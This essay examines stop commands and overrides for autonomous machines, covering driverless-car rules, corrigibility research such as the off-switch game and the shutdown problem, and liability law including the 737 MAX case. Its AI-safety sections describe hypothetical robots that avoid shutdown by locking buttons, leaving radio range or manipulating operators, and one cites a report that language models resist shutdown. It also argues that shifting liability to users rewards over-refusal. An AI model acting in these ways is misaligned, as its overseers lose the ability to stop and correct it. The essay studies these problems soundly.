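Suppose a car on a motorway loses one of its sensors. Its designers estimate that the chance of a crash is 1% for each minute it drives without the sensor and 0.1% for each minute it stands in a traffic lane. A recovery truck would take 20 minutes to arrive, so stopping in the lane carries a risk of about 2%. If a lay-by is 600 m ahead, the car can reach it in 30 seconds at 72 km/h with a risk of about 0.5%, so it should drive on. If the lay-by is 3 km ahead, the drive takes two and a half minutes and the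 risk is about 2.5%, so the car should stop where it is. The 1% estimate is the weak point in this calculation, because a car with a failed sensor is poorly equipped to assess how dangerous its own driving has become.

Regulators call the target a "minimal risk condition". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition covers only crash risk, so a car stopped in the path of an ambulance can meet it even while delaying a patient's care.

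Choosing a safe state therefore partly means choosing whose safety counts. In a factory, the machine's designer makes this choice, and the people at risk are mostly workers whose employer can ask for changes. On a public road, the vehicle's manufacturer makes it, but other road users and patients in ambulances bear some of the consequences. The passenger usually has little say, even though they may be the only person at the scene.

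The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let local emergency officials declare a zone off limits to driverless cars. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. It must also answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to take manual control of a car. The rules became official on 28 April 2026, but some provisions take effect later.

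Most of these powers are commands to move. A right to stop the car would not have helped the ambulance crew in San Francisco, because the car had already stopped and they needed it to move. According to SFMTA, firefighters with a car in their way first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each failed attempt delays the emergency response.

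The new rules should shorten this process, but they depend on the company having enough staff on a bad day. A company that left a dispatcher on the line for 53 minutes would need far more capacity to answer every call in 30 seconds. The two-minute rule also works only if a car can obey an instruction to leave while still waiting for an answer to its own question.

### Mistakes, children and attackers

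A machine that obeys every stop command will also obey accidental ones. ISO 13850 allows a protective shroud around the button to make accidental presses less likely, but the machine doesn't judge whether a press was sincere. A false stop on a factory line usually means some lost production time. An abrupt stop on an escalator could throw people down the steps, so a designer who expects children to play with the button should make the escalator slow gradually.

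It is usually safer to check a person before letting them restart a machine than before letting them stop it. If a child in a driverless car presses "stop", the car can pull over and then ask an adult whether to continue. If the child switches on manual mode, the car can't safely obey first and ask afterwards, because it may have left the road by then. The separate reset in ISO 13850 follows the same logic by giving people time to find out why somebody pressed the stop button.

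An attacker can exploit a machine's readiness to stop. Many wireless controls halt a machine when they lose the signal, which is sensible if the link breaks but also lets anyone with a jammer stop it. If one message can reach a whole fleet of cars, a false stop command could block a city's roads, much as the fault in Wuhan did.

A remote stop command needs more checking than a stop button on the machine. Someone has to be there to press the button, and it normally halts only the section of machinery that the designer assigned to it. A message sent to a thousand cars could come from anywhere, so it is worth taking a few seconds to verify the sender. The cars could also park instead of halting in their lanes, which would reduce the damage from a false command and serve most genuine ones just as well.

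### Whether bystanders should be able to stop a machine

A factory's emergency stop button works for a visitor as well as for the operator. There are good reasons to give bystanders a similar power over driverless cars and delivery robots. They bear some of the risk without having chosen it, and they may notice something the machine's sensors miss, such as a person trapped underneath.

Even the police may have no direct way to halt a driverless car. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes an incident on a California freeway on 6 November 2026. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic while others cleared debris, and a Waymo tried to get around them. The officers had not been in contact with Waymo, so they blocked the car with their patrol cars, relying on its collision avoidance in place of a stop command.

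Anybody can already stop a self-driving car by standing in front of it, including someone who wants to harass or rob the passenger. A stop button for bystanders would make this easier, and the passenger might be unable to get the car moving again. A bystander's stop could instead take effect at once but apply only to the car beside them, and end after about a minute if remote staff had checked the cameras and seen no reason to extend it. If staff hadn't responded by then, the car should stay where it is, because someone might be trapped underneath. An attacker could then keep the car stopped for longer only if staff were too busy to respond, as they were during the San Francisco power cut.

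## Whether a robot that judges its operators stays correctable

Unlike a factory machine, a robot that plans ahead might keep its operator from stopping it by locking the cover of its stop button, driving out of radio range or talking her out of pressing the button. If it also estimates how reliable she is, a low estimate may give it a reason to do so, because her stop commands would then look like mistakes.

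AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair a broken stop button, or at least reports the fault. It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

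Soares and colleagues expect capable systems to fail these requirements by default, because a system can usually achieve its goal better if it keeps running and keeps that goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the need to keep running with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with a task to finish can therefore have a reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't fear death.

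A robot that weighs instructions by how reliable it believes a person to be is hard to correct when it underestimates that person. Suppose a household robot wrongly concludes that its owner is careless, and she tells it to reset its estimate of her. It will give this instruction little weight, and the further its estimate falls below her true reliability, the harder the estimate is for her to correct. The robot would also have little reason to report a broken stop button if it expected her to press the button needlessly.

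### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a simple model. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the plan is for her.

Suppose the robot believes a plan is worth +10 to its operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the operator's decision, she chooses wrongly with probability ε. She approves a good plan with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth 6(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 6 − 10ε. The robot should wait only if ε is below 0.4.

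Once the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so it waits only if ε is below 0.05. The table shows the effect for a person who errs 10% of the time.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for this person | Robot waits if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |
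| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.01 |

In this example, the limit on ε equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so the robot waits only for someone it expects to be wrong less often than itself. This is a sensible way to choose between two advisers, but it means that an operator can lose the power to stop the robot just because the robot has become more confident, even if her own behaviour has not changed.

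The robot tolerates more operator error when a bad plan would be disastrous. If a good plan is worth 10, a bad one is worth −1,000 and the robot is 99.9% sure that its plan is good, it will wait for any operator who errs less than about 9% of the time. But the robot has to know that the plan could be disastrous, and a robot that urgently needs stopping may not know this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that however confident a robot is, waiting for the decision of a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives. If she switches it off, the plan was bad for her, so nothing of value is lost. A robot that is completely certain of its plan's value has reason to wait only if the person never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling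 game* (2025) also concludes that if the person sometimes errs, the robot will disable its switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not be able to switch a robot off. They say it would be irresponsible, for example, to put a big red off switch in a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They add that this does not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's judgement.

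Designers cannot fix the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot was most useful to its users when its uncertainty about their preferences matched the real uncertainty. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### When the robot misunderstands the person

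The off-switch result depends on the robot having a correct model of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that chooses between a cautious action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In one robot in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

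A faulty robot prefers the risky action for everybody. In 5% of cases, it works for a person whom the action harms, and it continues even when she tells it to shut down. These cases lower the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the robots do more harm than good on average, whatever instructions people give.

Carey's robot ignores the person's command to shut down even though it assumes that she chooses the best action more than 99% of the time. It does so because, under its faulty model, shutting down would not be best for any preferences she could have.

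Carey then considers robots with a fixed rule to shut down on command. The person can tell every robot to take the cautious action and shut down any that takes the risky one. The nine in ten that work properly produce 1 each and the faulty ones produce 0, so the average is 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the robots can find a route on which nobody can give them the shutdown command. A faulty robot will take that route because it can predict that it would otherwise have to shut down.

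Soares and colleagues had made a similar objection. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by turning it off, because it is uncertain about which drug is best but not about the aim, which its programmers got wrong.

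Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' proposal that a robot obey for a trial period while it tests its model of the operator. Suppose the robot's program treats "shut down" and "pause" as the same command. It will predict the operator's orders perfectly during the trial, because it cannot tell the two apart. Afterwards it may pause when she wants it to shut down.

A robot with a sound model may still fail to wait. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that it might not value learning about the person's preferences, or might value learning but not be certain that it would learn her actual preferences. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn about her preferences only by letting her decide. They note that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A robot that keeps a detailed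 record of its operator has such a source.

### When the robot knows something the operator does not

A robot may also bypass an operator it considers faultless. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code to delete files on a person's computer. The code works on only one version of her operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and she knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

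| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she does best to refuse with the old system and agree with the new one, for an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. She makes no mistakes in either case. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing her because it knows that old-version code can do little harm.

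The assistant would do even better by telling her which code it has. She could then approve only code that matches her system, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make every decision. This is a reason to show a surgeon or driver what the machine's sensors detect before the machine acts on it.

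Partial measures can make the robot defer less often, however. Garber and colleagues found this in some cases when the person had more information or the robot had less, and a limited channel of communication could have the same effect. Their model also assumes that the person is rational, that asking her has no drawback and that the game has only one round. In a moving car, asking takes time, which strengthens the robot's reason to act alone.

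### Deference as a fixed rule

All these results concern robots that defer when they calculate that deferring is worthwhile. Another approach is to make the robot defer regardless of what it calculates.

Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that a system does its operator no harm on average if it meets three conditions. It must be obedient, so that it shuts down whenever she tells it to. It must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever her information suggests that stopping would be better than continuing. It must also be cautious, so that a shutdown never leaves her worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this last condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

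The main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window when she closes the old one. A second chatbot also manipulates her and ignores her instructions, but it correctly works out whether the conversation is good for her and stops when it isn't. This produces good results as long as the chatbot understands her values correctly. But she has no control over it, and if she wants it to obey her, it fails her.

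A robot that rates its operator as inattentive could make better use of that trust estimate by getting her attention than by giving less weight to her stop command. It could wake her, show her what it is about to do, or slow down until she has looked, which would strengthen her control.

Carey and Everitt propose that a system pursue its task only in ways that satisfy the three conditions. They acknowledge that to check for vigilance and caution exactly, the system would have to know the person's values, and if it knew them it could simply act on them. Obedience doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other programs.

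Some researchers instead try to remove the robot's reason to interfere with the button by rewarding it for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that the wrong reward makes the problem worse. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for its task, the operator has a 30% chance of pressing the button, and the robot can give up 1 unit of reward either to lock the button or to provoke her into pressing it.

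| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Lock it | Provoke her to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If a robot's reward for shutting down is too small, it locks its shutdown button, and if the reward is too large, it behaves alarmingly until its operator presses the button. It leaves the button alone when shutting down is worth as much to it as continuing. Carey points out that a robot might gain slightly by reusing the button's parts for something else, which would be enough to upset this balance. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves more generally that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press, even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

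*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every setting. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety above the task. If a robot adds everything into one score, it will ignore a stop command that carries a 20-point penalty when its task earns 1,000 points. A strict ranking prevents this because no task reward can outweigh safety, but it also prevents reasonable trade-offs. If the ranking compares probabilities, reducing even a one-in-a-million chance that the stop button is faulty could take priority over all useful work, and the robot might keep testing the button instead.

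### The case against fixed deference

A robot that always defers will defer to people who should not control it. A thief could stop a security robot, and a confused patient could stop the machine that keeps him breathing. Carey and Everitt write that human control is "not a panacea" because users may make harmful requests, and that designers sometimes have to limit users' control.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary from case to case. It also drops the usual requirement that a system never cause its own shutdown, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. A robot about to override an operator could likewise announce its plan and invite people nearby to stop it.

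Making exceptions to stop commands is hard. Someone has to list the circumstances in advance, or the robot has to recognise them, in which case whether the stop works again depends on the robot's judgement. Malicious stop commands are probably rare, so even an accurate detector might refuse more legitimate commands than malicious ones. For a robot that is safe when stopped, exceptions aren't worth that risk.

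The breathing machine is different because stopping it could kill the patient. Its designers can make the stop command do something safer, such as sound an alarm and hand over to a nurse. They can also decide who has access to the button. Neither measure requires the machine to judge whether the person pressing the button is sensible.

### Layers that trust can and cannot reach

A layered design limits what a trust estimate can affect. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer that counteracts an advanced agent's incentive to resist when authorised people change its goals.

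For a robot that judges its operators, the layers might look like this:

| Type of command | Effect of the trust estimate | What the robot checks instead |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as "go left" | The robot may question, modify or refuse it | Nothing further |
| Stop | None | Nothing for a button on the robot, the sender's identity for a remote command |
| Inspect or reset the trust estimate | None | The person's authority |
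| Retrain the robot or change its limits | None | The authority of two people |

A robot can check whether someone has the authority to command it, for example by verifying a password or key, without judging whether that person is reliable. A thief with the key would pass this check, which is why retraining the robot might require two people. Stopping it should require only one, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken change to the robot's goals.

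The stop command has to halt the robot, not just its safety checks. A drunk driver should be able to stop the car but not necessarily to switch off its alcohol check. If operators could use the stop command to switch off such checks, they could defeat any override. An airliner cannot stop in midair, so its pilots need a way to cut off a system such as MCAS.

The harder problem is that trust can affect the stop indirectly, through the robot's plans. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that one operator stops it on 30% of trips, for ten minutes each time. Stops then delay it by an average of three minutes a trip. A detour out of radio range would add two minutes, so a robot that minimises delay takes the detour. The robot would obey any stop command it received, but its record of the operator has led it to choose a route where it can't receive one.

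The robot could instead plan as though no stop will come, which is roughly how the method known as utility indifference works. The detour would then waste two minutes with no benefit, but the robot would still go out of range if that route were shorter. Carey and Everitt describe an improved version, causal indifference, in which the system prepares both for a stop and for no stop but ignores any effect of its own actions on which one happens. The route out of range then scores badly because the robot could not obey a stop there. Even this method gives the robot no reason to keep the operator properly informed.

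Soares and colleagues would object to relying on a layer alone. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooler to counteract the heat, instead of changing the design. They think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, since one more intelligent than its designers might find a way around any barrier.

That objection is weak for a wheelchair or a crane, whose program cannot form a plan about its own switch. Soares and colleagues themselves say it is straightforward to make simple machines shut down at the press of a button. The objection matters more as designers put general-purpose AI models in charge of robots. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which reports that unfinished tasks lead some advanced language models to resist shutdown.

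Training might reduce such resistance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that a system rewarded for deferring, and penalised for avoiding shutdown, could become stably corrigible. But this deference might not hold in situations unlike those in training, as emergencies often are, so a robot trained this way still needs a stop that works even when the robot does not defer.

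## Who is responsible when an override causes harm

Even a stop button that always works cannot prevent harm in the seconds before someone presses it. If a car automatically brakes for the shadow of an overpass and a lorry hits it from behind, responsibility for the injuries could fall on either driver, the carmaker or the supplier of the sensor.

The word "responsible" has three meanings here. An automatic braking system is causally responsible for a crash that would not have happened without it. Moral responsibility requires a person who could have foreseen and prevented the harm, such as an engineer who had seen the system react to shadows and released it anyway. Legal responsibility means having to pay damages or being subject to punishment. A carmaker may be legally responsible for a defect that was nobody's fault, and an engineer who is morally responsible may never be taken to court.

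### Four ways an override can end in harm

When a car wrongly brakes for a shadow, the driver is not to blame. The people who designed, approved or maintained the system are responsible.

Responsibility is harder to judge when a system fails to override its operator. Suppose a driver is looking at her phone and her car's emergency braking fails to react to a pedestrian. Her mistake came first, and the system's failure doesn't excuse it. How much responsibility the maker shares depends on what people could reasonably expect the system to do, since an older car without automatic braking would also have hit the pedestrian.

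Sometimes an override is right and still hurts somebody. A car brakes for a child who really is in the road, and a motorcyclist behind it is thrown off and breaks a leg. If braking was the best choice on the information available, there may be nobody to blame, but the motorcyclist still has a good claim to help with the cost.

Finally, a person may force the machine past its refusal. The decision is then partly theirs, though the machine still carries it out.

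### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested how people judge wrong and missed overrides. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could overrule the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In the "bad intervention" stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second steered into the pedestrian. In the "missed intervention" stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

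After a bad intervention, people rated the driver who made the mistake about 64 points higher on blame than the driver who did not. It made no reliable difference whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine, so people do blame a machine for a wrong override.

When both drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The size of the gap varied a great deal:

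| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Shared cars compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories laid out as newspaper reports | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same reports, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

In the second study, a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian scored 75.6 for blame, while a machine that failed to correct a human driver's fatal mistake scored 48.5. Having a person in the car seems to reduce the blame placed on the machine.

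Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with carmakers, who will have little reason to improve their designs. They point out that until the 1960s people blamed crash injuries on bad driving, and that it took regulation to make manufacturers build cars that protected their occupants. The worry is reasonable, but the gap in the most representative sample was 2.6 points out of 100, which is unlikely to sway many juries on its own. The participants also judged invented crashes, and they answered between 2016 and 2019, before driverless taxis were common.

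People also blame drivers for crashes they could hardly have prevented. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time and then suddenly tells the driver to take over. The driver fails and the car crashes. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

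Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but did not blame them any less for it. They rated the driver's blame 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's, and blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read. Beckers and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome. They add that carmakers' terms of use already assign liability to the driver by requiring constant vigilance.

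*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found the opposite bias. In the study, 198 people each judged six stories about crashes, each caused by a single driver, either human or machine, and they blamed the machines more for the same mistakes. This conflicts with the finding that the type of driver made no reliable difference after a bad intervention. It doesn't contradict the result for two drivers who both err, because those participants could choose between blaming a person and blaming a machine.

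Earlier work is just as divided. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally bad accident. In another, people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

Few of these experiments concern machines that disobey. The closest, *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), described a drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system deciding whether to bomb a terrorist compound when a child was nearby. Participants blamed the human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice. One possible reason is that a pilot who cancels seems to be letting down his superiors, while people don't think of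 a machine as having loyalties. If so, people might tolerate a machine's refusal even where a person would be fired for the same thing. Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked participants how much blame a robot deserved, but only for its response to dangerous instructions.

### The responsibility gap

Ordinary ideas of blame assume that someone understood the machine and could control it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it learned after leaving the factory, the manufacturer and the operator may both be unable to predict it, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

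A wheelchair that learns to rate its user's reliability could cause harm for which no one is clearly responsible. Suppose that after recording a user's steering for months, it rates her as unreliable, overrides a correct turn and hits a passer-by. The designers wrote the learning rule but never saw the rating, and the user supplied the data without knowing how the wheelchair would interpret it.

In practice, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes the idea as disproportionate blame for operators who had limited control.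 It also cites research in which people held even the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm. Elish drew her idea from case studies, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, so it describes a recurring pattern but doesn't measure how common it is.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern fairly well. An Uber test car detected her a few seconds before the collision but did not brake, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A county prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The back-up driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been distracted, so she was partly at fault, but she was the only one convicted of a crime.

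*Hiding Behind Machines* warns that operators may become scapegoats, but also that people may use machines to evade punishment. A manager who wants to bar a worker from a task could let a robot do it, based on the robot's low trust estimate for that worker. Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistaken override, because the blame would then fall on the machine.

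One influential reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a machine without controlling its every movement. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The machine must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

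The wheelchair fails both tests because it ignored a good reason for turning and nobody who understood its estimate was in a position to answer for it. The designers could fix this by having a therapist review the estimate every month, with the power to reset it, and by letting the user insist on a turn. Since these safeguards are possible, the gap would result from a design choice, and the people who left them out could be blamed for it.

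But a company could meet the second condition on paper by naming a supervisor who has no time to check anything, and that supervisor would be another crumple zone. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a similar problem in cars, where automation does part of the driving but society still holds drivers responsible. It studies one arrangement in which the driver continuously corrects the automation through the steering wheel and another in which she intervenes only when necessary. Drivers who rely too much on automation can become less vigilant and slower to react, so a driver who only has to step in occasionally may have the authority to intervene but not be ready to do so.

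### Who answered for the 737 MAX

MCAS, the system that repeatedly pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, followed rules that people at Boeing had written and approved. It did not learn, so there was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

Some of the early blame fell on the pilots. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, Boeing stressed that the crew of the previous flight had dealt with the same fault using an existing procedure. In May 2019, two months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House Transportation Committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. The Indonesian investigators did criticise the Lion Air pilots, but the crew had never heard of MCAS and so could not have understood it. By the test of meaningful human control, the responsibility traces back to Boeing.

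The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told its regulator. In 2021, the Justice Department charged the company with defrauding the government but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash victims to reopen the case* (2026) recounts what followed. In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, the department offered a new deal that dropped the charge, and O'Connor dismissed the case that November.

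Under the final deal, Boeing owed a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance programmes (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Judge O'Connor said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Prosecutors tried only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

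The courts therefore never decided whether it was a crime to build MCAS as Boeing did, but they did rule on causation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), written by the families' lawyer, the families proved that Boeing's deception directly harmed the 346 people who died. If Boeing had told the regulator the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented the crashes. On this reasoning, a manufacturer can be responsible for what it concealed about an override as well as for the override itself.

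Most families settled their civil claims confidentially. Swissinfo's *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen* lists three jury awards over the Ethiopian crash: $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. Two Ethiopian cases were still open after the August award, while the last Lion Air case had settled in February. By comparison, the two funds Boeing set up under its criminal settlements hold $944.5 million in total, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. That is about $2.7 million for each person who died.

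These juries decided only how much Boeing should pay. Boeing had accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and its lawyer told the court in May that the amount was the only point of disagreement, according to Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*. The trials don't test Awad and colleagues' prediction about juries, because no jury had to divide the blame between Boeing and the pilots.

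### What driving law requires

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. Under an amendment in force since March 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with this duty if either the system meets the international technical rules for vehicles or the driver can override it or switch it off.

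Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a carmaker that designs its own kind of override must let the driver overrule it. If the override follows a UN regulation, that regulation determines when the driver may intervene. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats the requirement for a driver as met while an approved automated driving system is in use, so a passenger in a driverless taxi may have no right under the convention to overrule the system.

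The treaty binds countries, not carmakers, and does not settle who pays after a crash. But whether the occupant can override the system can affect who gets blamed. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the occupant had no wheel, pedals or button to intervene with. If the car has an off-switch, people can ask why the driver didn't use it. That is a fair question if the car drifted out of its lane for ten seconds, but not if it braked for a shadow and a lorry hit it one second later.

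### What product-liability law requires

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Under both, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

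The new directive explicitly covers software, and a court has to take into account whether a product can go on learning after its sale. This closes much of the responsibility gap for compensation, because a manufacturer can't just say that the wheelchair taught itself to distrust its user. The manufacturer may still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries can restrict this defence. A manufacturer might try this defence for a strange learned estimate, but the obvious reply is that anyone could have foreseen that some estimates would be wrong.

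The victim has the best claim when the car was wrong to override the driver, although one false alarm may not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a perfect sensor. When the car failed to override the driver and should have, the claim depends largely on what the maker led people to expect. A maker that sells a car as able to detect pedestrians at night may face a claim if it can't, but a car isn't defective just because a later model brakes better. When the override was right, the injured motorcyclist has no claim under the directive because the car wasn't defective, so she has to rely on insurance.

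The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can shift blame to the driver. If a brake defect and a driver on her phone together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer still owes the pedestrian full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of that from the driver. The manufacturer can owe less only if the injured person was at fault, so the driver might receive less for her own injuries. For pedestrians, this rule avoids the bias in the experiments, because they don't need a court to decide whether the manufacturer or the driver was more at fault.

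### Whether a user who insists should be liable

Slavkovik and colleagues would make users who overrule a machine's refusal accept liability for the result. In one of their examples, a passenger who has to get to a hospital forces a taxi to make an illegal U-turn that it had refused to make.

Holding users responsible when they insist on a command the robot has refused has some appeal. If insisting had no consequences, a refusal would be little more than a nuisance, and reckless users could leave the manufacturer to pay for the harm they cause. A person who knowingly takes a decision away from a machine also takes on some moral responsibility for the result.

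But people under pressure cannot consent meaningfully. A passenger whose father is having a heart attack would agree to almost anything, and she has no time to find out how dangerous the U-turn is. Slavkovik and colleagues want consent particularly where users may insist only in an emergency, which is where consent means least. Courts in many countries can set aside an agreement that exploits someone's emergency, so they might not uphold the transfer of responsibility.

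Her consent also can't bind a cyclist whom the taxi hits during the U-turn. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The passenger may share the blame for the illegal turn, but if a faulty camera caused the collision, the manufacturer remains liable for the defect, which she didn't know about when she agreed to the U-turn.

The rule would also reward manufacturers for making robots that refuse too often. Suppose a taxi refuses one request in 100, passengers insist on half of those, and the manufacturer sheds its liability each time they insist. If the taxi refused one request in ten and passengers still insisted on half, the manufacturer would shed liability for ten times as many requests, even if most of them were harmless.

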